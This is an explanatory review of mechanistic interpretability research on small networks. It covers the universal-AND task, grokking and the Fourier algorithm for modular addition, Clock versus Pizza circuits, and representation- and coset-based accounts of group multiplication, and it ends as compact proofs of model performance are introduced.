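Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal-AND task, usually with 100 features, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. The features were not in superposition, so the difficulty came only from having fewer neurons than the 4,950 pairs of features. In the solution that training found, each feature feeds every neuron and every neuron contributes to every output, unlike in the solution with small random subsets. The weights take roughly two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern.

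For any two features a and b, this divides the neurons into four groups by the signs of their two weights. The table shows the activation of each group with a bias of 0.05 and no other active features. The bottom row is the sum of the groups with matching signs minus the sum of those with opposite signs, all multiplied by four.

| Signs of the weights from a and b | Neither active | Only a active | Only b active | Both active |
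|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| −, − | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +, − | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −, + | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result is exactly the AND. Other active features add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. The signs are the same as in the read-off for random weights, and Newgas found a similar pattern after fixing the first layer at random values and training only the read-offs. Learning the two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor, so much of the network's performance comes from the read-offs.

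Different read-offs from the same four groups give other logical functions, including XOR. Sam Marks had observed that probes can often read the XOR of unrelated features from language models. This was puzzling, because a probe for feature a might learn "a XOR b" from data in which b is always absent, and then fail when b appears. Newgas calculates that XOR needs larger read-off weights than a alone, so a probe trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights should usually learn a.

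Newgas also gives an approximate explanation of why training produces the dense solution. A small random subset gives each neuron less noise but leaves fewer neurons to average over per pair. The estimated variance of a reading is about k²/d for the dense circuit and k/(√d log²n) for the subset construction, so the dense circuit has lower variance when k is small compared with √d/log²n. This comparison only applies to very wide layers. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the subset construction's formula sets p to about 0.67, which isn't sparse. Weight decay may be a simpler explanation, since it favours many small weights over a few large ones.

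Training doesn't always find the dense circuit. When 10 or more of the 100 features were active, some networks mostly added the two inputs together, especially if there were no more neurons than features. Others barely changed their first layer and relied on the read-offs. The task also affects which circuit training finds. Adler, Shavit and Dan Alistarh trained small networks to compute a limited selection of ANDs instead of every pair, and found signs that each AND had its own set of neurons, as in Adler and Shavit's construction.

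## How was modular addition reverse engineered with Fourier analysis?

Researchers designed the universal-AND task to study superposition. The best-known reverse-engineered network came instead from research into why networks seemed to learn a general rule long after they had memorised their training data.

### Grokking

In modular addition, we add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P, the modulus. On a clock, P is 12, so 9 + 5 is 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on this and similar operations. They showed each network part of an operation's table of results and tested it on the rest, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku.

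In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. When networks learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 percent. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised, even with 95 percent of the table.

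Each number reaches the network as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. For a prime P, multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo P is therefore the same task for the network as adding modulo P − 1, because the two tables are identical once the symbols are renamed. The network has to learn any order among the symbols from the table itself. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay roughly on a circle.

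Grokking also occurs outside such tables. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without a neural network. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) lists several competing explanations, including changes in the size of the weights and competition between memorising and more efficient mechanisms. Modular addition is useful for comparing these explanations because researchers can find out what the network computes before and after the jump.

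### The network and its task

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The layer has four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU neurons. The input is "a b =", and the output is 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network converts these into probabilities, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 4.73.

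There are 12,769 possible input pairs. The researchers trained the network on a random 30 percent of them, with strong weight decay, and tested it on the rest. It quickly fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy approached 100 percent only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

Tom Lieberum, an independent researcher, had noticed that the activations of such networks rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm. They first described it in an online write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022).

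### Addition as rotation

Suppose we place the numbers from 0 to P − 1 evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, so we get the remainder automatically. We can also go around the circle in larger steps and place the number a at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency. For each frequency it uses, the network does the following:

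1. The embedding, a table that assigns a vector to each symbol, supplies cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb).

2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute a score, which is highest when c is the correct answer:

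   cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

4. The output weights also add up the scores from the different frequencies.

(The paper's summary of the algorithm misprints the first identity, with cos(wₖa) twice instead of cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb). A later section has it right.)

Most of this is easy for a neural network. It doesn't have to calculate cosines, because the embedding can store the value for each of the 113 symbols. The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of two numbers that the network already has, with fixed weights cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc). Step 2 is difficult because it multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, and a layer of weights can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

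The network has two ways to multiply. An attention head multiplies the information at each position by a weight that says how much attention to pay to it, and two of the four heads use this to form products of waves. The neurons can also produce products, because a ReLU bends the sum of two waves. Nanda and Lieberum give the approximation

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wₖa) + cos(wₖb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wₖa) + 0.695 cos(wₖb) + 0.43 cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb)

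The last term is the kind of product that step 2 needs. The terms that depend on only one input cancel when the output weights combine many neurons.

### A worked example

For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further around the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.

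The network computes the cosine and sine of the summed angle from products of the inputs' cosines and sines. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and 0.62 and −0.78 for 6. By the identities in step 2, the cosine of the summed angle is (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the sine is 0.97. Step 3 compares these values with the cosine and sine of each possible answer. The table shows the scores at frequencies 1 to 3, since frequencies 4 to 6 would only repeat them.

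| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.62. With each of the other two frequencies, the correct answer also scores 1, but different wrong answers come second. When we add the scores from all three frequencies, the correct answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5.

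A single frequency works much less well when P = 113. For any frequency, two wrong answers score cos(2π/113), which is only about 0.0015 below the correct answer's score of 1. The network could widen this gap by making its weights very large, but weight decay penalises that.

Adding frequencies is a more efficient solution. At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are those 8 away from the correct one, but frequency 35 gives them a score of −0.99. Frequencies 14 and 35 both give high scores to the answers 16 away, but frequency 52 gives those −0.65. The trained network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight these equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

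Using all 56 frequencies would separate the answers even better, but a network can work with fewer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that on the order of log P randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a gap that also grows like log P.

### Why Fourier analysis fits the task

*Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness'*, an online post about the algorithm, argues that trigonometry, which seems a roundabout way to add whole numbers, looks much more natural once we consider the network's inputs. These are one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Modulo 7, the number 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The position of the 1 identifies the number, and no entry has the value 3.

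We can treat a one-hot vector as a function on the numbers from 0 to P − 1. Let f be the function for a, so that f(x) is 1 if x = a and 0 otherwise, and let g be the function for b. The *convolution* of f and g is

(f ∗ g)(c) = Σₓ f(x) g(c − x)

where c − x is taken modulo P. Only x = a contributes to the sum, because f is 0 everywhere else. What remains is g(c − a), which is 1 exactly when c = a + b. So f ∗ g is the one-hot vector for a + b, and adding two numbers modulo P is the same as convolving their one-hot vectors.

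The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a function as a combination of waves. Its value at frequency k is

F(k) = Σₓ f(x) e^(−iwₖx)

where e^(iθ) is shorthand for cos θ + i sin θ. To transform the convolution, we split e^(−iwₖc) into e^(−iwₖx) times e^(−iwₖ(c − x)). The double sum over c and x then separates into two factors:

Σ꜀ Σₓ f(x) g(c − x) e^(−iwₖc) = F(k) G(k)

A convolution combines every position in one vector with every position in the other, but after the transform it takes only one multiplication per frequency. For our one-hot vectors, F(k) is e^(−iwₖa) and G(k) is e^(−iwₖb), so the product is e^(−iwₖ(a + b)). Its real and imaginary parts are the two identities in step 2 of the algorithm (with a minus sign on the sine). Transforming back gives the output at position c:

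(1/P) (1 + 2 Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)))

where k runs from 1 to (P − 1)/2. Apart from constants, this is the sum of scores that the network computes, but with every frequency included. Modulo 7, the cosines sum to 3 for the correct answer and −½ for the others, so the formula gives exactly 1 and 0.

The Fourier basis is the only basis that *diagonalises* every convolution. Convolution with a fixed function is a linear map, and a basis diagonalises a map if the map only rescales each basis vector. One of these maps shifts every entry by one position. If a shift only rescales a vector, each entry must equal the one before it times some fixed factor. After P steps around the circle we return to the starting value, so the factor is a Pth root of 1. There are P such roots, and each gives one wave, so the basis is unique up to the scale of the waves. If we use only real numbers, each frequency has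 a cosine and a sine instead, and a shift rotates the plane they span.

The derivation also explains why the choice of frequencies looks arbitrary. When P is prime, multiplying every number by k modulo P shuffles the symbols and turns frequency k into frequency 1. The network starts with no information about the order of the symbols, so nothing in the task favors one frequency over another. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and each used its own set of three or four frequencies.

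However, this only shows that Fourier features suit modular addition. As *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out, it doesn't follow that training must find them.

### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence for the algorithm, starting with the periodic patterns. Only six of the 56 frequencies in the embedding's Fourier transform had a substantial size, whereas the transform would be spread over all 56 if the embedding had no special relationship to waves. Five of the six, the *key frequencies*, also appear to matter in later parts of the network. The sixth appears only in the embedding, which shows that waves in the weights are not enough by themselves to establish what the network uses.

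More direct evidence comes from the weights that connect the neurons to the logits. If the network uses this algorithm, these weights should contain only ten directions, the cosines and sines of the five key frequencies. The part of the weights outside those directions has a norm less than 0.55 percent of the total. When the researchers projected the neurons' activations onto each of the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of wₖ(a + b) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance, so the neurons do compute the sums in step 2.

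They also fitted the logits with a weighted sum of the five functions cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). The fit has only five coefficients, but it explains 95 percent of the variance in about 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of a, b and c. When they replaced the real logits with the fitted values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with waves of one key frequency and their products explains more than 85 percent of the variance in activation. These neurons fall into groups by frequency, and the output weights of each group contain only that group's frequency.

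Finally, the researchers edited the network to test whether it depends on these components:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons' activations | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
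| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row is the most convincing, because without the ten directions the network does worse than uniform guessing. The improvements in the other rows suggest that the rest of the activity is mostly noise, but they are less impressive than the percentages suggest, because the original network already answers everything correctly with almost complete confidence.

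The researchers also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training. Every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm, though the fit was sometimes worse. In a network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64 percent of the variance in the logits.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested whether the algorithm depends on the training method. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with various optimisers and with an alternative to backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change. All the methods that led to grokking produced the same Fourier computation, but the number of neurons sharing it varied widely. The effective number was about 154 out of 256 with a standard method, and it rose to 254 when the researchers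 equalised the size of the learning signal across neurons.

In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda says that of the algorithms found inside networks, he is most confident that this one is really there. However, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the 2023 paper describes the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the ReLUs turn one into the other.

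Yip and colleagues filled this gap for a related transformer that always pays equal attention to both numbers. Averaging the two inputs' waves in this way produces waves at half the required angle, wₖ(a + b)/2, and the neurons have to double it. Each neuron mainly handles one frequency and shifts its wave by its own phase φ. Its output weights have a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

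∫ ReLU(cos(wₖ(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wₖc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in the school method of estimating an integral. This transformer uses a variant of the algorithm in which the scores also depend on a − b, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the original network.

### What happens before the jump

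Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for early signs of it in copies of the network saved throughout training. They used two *progress measures*, quantities that change gradually before test accuracy improves.

*Restricted loss* measures how well the network would do with only the Fourier algorithm. The researchers take the Fourier transform of the logits, keep only the constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and recalculate the loss. For *excluded loss*, they delete only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training pairs. A memorised table should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting five of them should have little effect. If the network relies on the Fourier algorithm, the same deletion should ruin its answers.

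These measures divide the main run into three phases:

- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss both fall, while restricted loss stays high. The network fits the training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training and test loss hardly change, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network is gradually replacing its memorised answers with the Fourier algorithm. The sum of the squared weights also falls.
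- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The sum of the squared weights drops sharply as the network removes what is left of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly falls.

The algorithm is largely in place well before the jump in test accuracy. Until the cleanup, the memorised part adds noise to the network's answers on new pairs. When the researchers removed this noise by keeping only the key frequencies, accuracy improved earlier in training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides grokking into three stages, with weight decay pruning the unneeded frequencies.

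Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network changes solutions because of weight decay. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, but the weights the Fourier algorithm needs don't grow with the number of pairs. With enough data, the algorithm can therefore reach a given training loss with smaller weights, although memorisation is easier to learn at first. The results from training on different amounts of data fit this explanation. Networks trained on 30 to 50 percent of the pairs grokked. Those trained on 60 percent or more generalised straight away, and those trained on 10 or 20 percent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53, which has far fewer pairs to memorise, the networks generalised only after the researchers made the weight decay five times stronger.

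Without weight decay, the network did not grok, and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the algorithm did not begin to form. But weight decay isn't always necessary, because Power and colleagues' million-step run on division grokked without it. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also led to grokking, while an l1 penalty on the weights did not. They speculate that sudden instabilities in training, which often accompany grokking in runs without weight decay, may have a similar effect to an explicit penalty.

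Kumar and Sankaranarayanan provide newer evidence of hidden progress, using a measure that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. Their *Fourier fraction* is the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on a + b. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using an unusual optimiser that takes steps of a fixed size however small the gradient is. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8 percent and the networks' answers on the training pairs were all correct. Meanwhile, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 percent.

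They also fitted new output weights to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. These reached 90 percent accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The hidden layer therefore contained the necessary information well before the network's own output weights extracted it accurately.

Progress measures of this kind are more useful for explaining a jump than for predicting one. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers usually derive them from the finished network and apply them to earlier stages of training. Computing restricted loss requires the key frequencies, which differ between runs and which nobody knows in advance. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when a jump will happen and that other tasks would need new measures. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that work across several such tasks without analysis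 of the algorithm, but these reveal less about what the network is learning.

The warning can also come very late. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted restricted loss to the task of deciding whether two numbers have the same parity. The adapted measure started to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. In one run on this task, the network took more than 9,000 epochs after fitting the training data to reach 95 percent test accuracy.

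They found an earlier signal by briefly changing the weight decay and then restoring it. Early in the wait, these changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, a brief increase reliably brought generalisation forward and a brief decrease delayed it, with larger changes having larger effects. The same pattern appeared in modular addition. This supports the idea that weight decay drives the later part of the process, though not simply by shrinking the weights, since in the odd-or-even task their overall size stayed within about 4 percent of its starting value throughout the wait.

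## Do networks learn the same algorithm, and can an explanation be proved?

Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Fourier algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay. This seemed to support *universality*, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and mechanisms. If the hypothesis is true, lessons from one small network should carry over to others; otherwise, researchers may have to analyse each network from scratch.

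### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others always attended equally to both numbers. Both kinds solved the task and placed the numbers on circles, but seemed to use the circles differently. Those with ordinary attention used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock* because it adds angles. Those with equal attention used a different algorithm, the *Pizza*.

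The Clock uses attention to multiply the two inputs' waves. If attention weights both inputs equally, the neurons receive only the average of the two numbers' vectors, which is the midpoint between two points on the circle. The table shows this midpoint for the four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, at frequency 1.

| Pair | Angles | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
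| 1 + 1 | 51.4° and 51.4° | 51.4° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 0° and 102.9° | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 205.7° and 257.1° | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 3 + 6 | 154.3° and 308.6° | 231.4° | 0.22 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, two on each side. Doubling the angle of the midpoints on either side gives 102.9°, the position of 2. Every other sum has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza.

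The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on, regardless of the side. It can do this with absolute values, each of which a pair of ReLUs can compute. For example, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t, so the network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs. Trained networks use a more elaborate version of this method, such as the integral that Yip and colleagues found in a transformer with equal attention.

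The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)|, and this factor carries over into the scores:

Clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

A Pizza is therefore unreliable when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. For 3 + 6, the factor is only 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2, so a network can compensate by using several frequencies.

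Zhong and colleagues tested these formulas by keeping only one circle in a network's embedding. In the network with equal attention, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall and to zero for certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the remaining scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

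They also defined two measures that classify a network automatically. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score responds to small changes in each number's vector. The two responses match in a Pizza, where only the sum of the vectors matters. *Distance irrelevance* is low when the score of the correct answer depends mostly on a − b. The network with equal attention had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention had 0.33 and 0.85.

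Zhong and colleagues blended constant and learned attention to find out what switches a network between the algorithms. Their attention rate runs from 0, where attention is constant, to 1, where it is fully learned. As the rate rose, networks of width 128 changed from Pizza to Clock at a fairly clear boundary, which was higher in wider networks. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because attention weights are still single numbers. Networks near the boundary may use a Clock at some frequencies and a Pizza at others.

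These results apply only to networks with clean circles. By a strict criterion, 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had them, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for future work.

### From addition to permutations

Researchers can also test universality by changing the task. The numbers in modular addition form a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the same set. One element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the rule is associative, so the placement of brackets doesn't matter. The permutations of a list also form a group, where combining two permutations means carrying out one and then the other.

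For example, let a swap the first two letters of a list and b swap the last two. We write ab for "first b, then a". Starting from ABC, b gives ACB, and then a gives CAB. Doing a first and then b gives BCA, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for every finite group. It relies on *representations*, which assign a matrix to each element in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, then ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The algorithm has three steps:

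1. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. If c is the correct answer, ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

We can represent each permutation of three letters as a 3-by-3 matrix with a single 1 in every row and column. The matrix for ab has the rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and turns (A, B, C) into (C, A, B). The trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of letters that stay in place. The score of an answer c is therefore the number of letters that ab and c put in the same place.

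These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so we can split off that direction. This leaves 2-by-2 matrices, called the standard representation, and lowers every trace by 1. The standard representation can't be split any further, which makes it an *irreducible representation*. Another is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The table shows the scores of all six possible answers, labelled by what they do to ABC.

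| Answer | CAB | ACB | BAC | CBA | ABC | BCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in the same place as in CAB | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard representation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sign representation | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard plus sign | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The standard representation alone puts the correct answer 2 points ahead. Adding the sign representation increases the lead to 3, much as adding frequencies does in modular addition.

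The Fourier algorithm is a special case. For modular addition, ρ(a) can be the 2-by-2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle wₖa. Its entries are the cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues found in the embedding, and each frequency gives a different representation. The trace in step 3 is 2 cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the algorithm mainly on S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, using a network with one hidden layer. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of the sign and standard representations. The traces of these two explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation lowered the loss by 70 percent. Of the 128 neurons, 119 handled the standard representation, 7 handled the sign and 2 were always inactive.

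The evidence for the multiplication step is weaker. Only 11 percent of the variance in the standard neurons matched ρ(ab), and about 77 percent matched ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone. Deleting the ρ(ab) part raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, so the network depends on it. But Chughtai and colleagues did not fully explain how ReLUs would multiply two 4-by-4 matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups and two architectures, and concluded that all the networks used their algorithm. However, networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different representations, in different numbers and sometimes in a different order. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but differ in the particular features they learn.

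### Matrices or cosets?

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment for permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the networks divide the permutations into *cosets*. A coset is built from a subgroup, which is a subset of a group that is itself a group. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a subgroup. Combining each of them with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

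One neuron can help determine whether ab belongs to this coset. Suppose b moves the object in place 5 to place j, and a moves whatever is in place i to place 1. The object ends up in place 1 exactly when i = j. In an example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron receives these values:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a, depending on i | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| From b, depending on j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

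The two values cancel exactly when i = j. The ReLU lets only positive sums through, so a second neuron with the opposite signs has to detect the negative ones. If either neuron is active, ab is not in the coset, and the output weights favour the answers outside it. The 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place together identify every permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (156 of S5 and 1,455 of S6) for the one whose cosets best matched the neuron's inputs. More than 99 percent of neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and for most of them the input hardly varied within a coset. When they deleted the neurons without this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

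They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They think the scores resemble traces because the network counts how many cosets ab and c have in common. In the example with three letters, "the first letter is C" describes a coset, so the number of letters in the same place is both a trace and a count of shared cosets. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone which one the network computes.

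Still, the two accounts are not equivalent. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, and a pattern that is constant on cosets usually involves more than one representation. The coset account doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one, and the matrix account doesn't predict that neurons take only a few distinct values.

### One circuit behind both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that explains both patterns. The standard representation of S5 consists of 4-by-4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each point corresponds to one of the five places. For permutations of four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron, which Wu and colleagues could plot directly from the weights of a trained network.

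The network then measures how far each point lies along one fixed direction, which gives every place j a number r(j). Stander and colleagues' values of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are an example. There is one neuron for each pair of places i and j, or several that add up to one, with the activation

ReLU(r(a⁻¹(i)) − r(b(j)))

Here b moves the object in place j to place b(j), and a moves the object in place a⁻¹(i) to place i. If ab moves the object from j to i, then b(j) and a⁻¹(i) are the same place and the activation is zero. Stander and colleagues described this neuron, but its values come from Chughtai and colleagues' matrices.

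What both earlier accounts lacked was a description of how the neurons work together. The output weights of neuron (i, j) lower the scores of the answers that move j to i. With all 25 neurons in place, and apart from an overall scale, the score of an answer c works out as

constant − Σⱼ ReLU(r(g(j)) − r(j)), where g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹

If c = ab, then g leaves everything in place and every term in the sum is zero. For any other c, g moves at least one place to another with a higher number, so the score is lower. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, every wrong answer scores at least 2 points less than the correct one. The score depends on the inputs and the answer only through g, so the correct answer beats the closest wrong answer by the same amount for every pair of inputs.

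This also explains why networks in the earlier work by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation much more often than the version of it multiplied by the sign, even though both use 4-by-4 matrices. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest set of points that the matrices permute has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Ranking all the representations of S5 by the size of this set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them.

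### Why the interventions did not settle the dispute

Both sides had edited their networks and obtained the results their accounts predicted. Chughtai and colleagues' deletions show which part of the activations matters, but patterns that are constant on cosets can lie in the same part, so the deletions fit either account.

Stander and colleagues designed their edits to test the coset account specifically. For example, the neurons detect when two values cancel, so reversing the sign of both values should not reduce accuracy, while reversing only one should reduce it severely. Wu and colleagues repeated these edits on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and zero by itself, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. The table shows the average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

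| Change | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

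Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. Stander and colleagues had considered the absolute-value result especially hard to explain without cosets, because it reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Wu and colleagues explain it more simply. ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles all the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

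A failed prediction in any of these tests would have been strong evidence against the coset account. The successful predictions are much weaker evidence for it, because networks that use a different algorithm pass the same tests.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing an explanation more strictly, by using it to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this requires no understanding and is impossible for large input spaces. A *compact proof* uses the explanation to avoid checking each input, so it guarantees a minimum accuracy with less computation.

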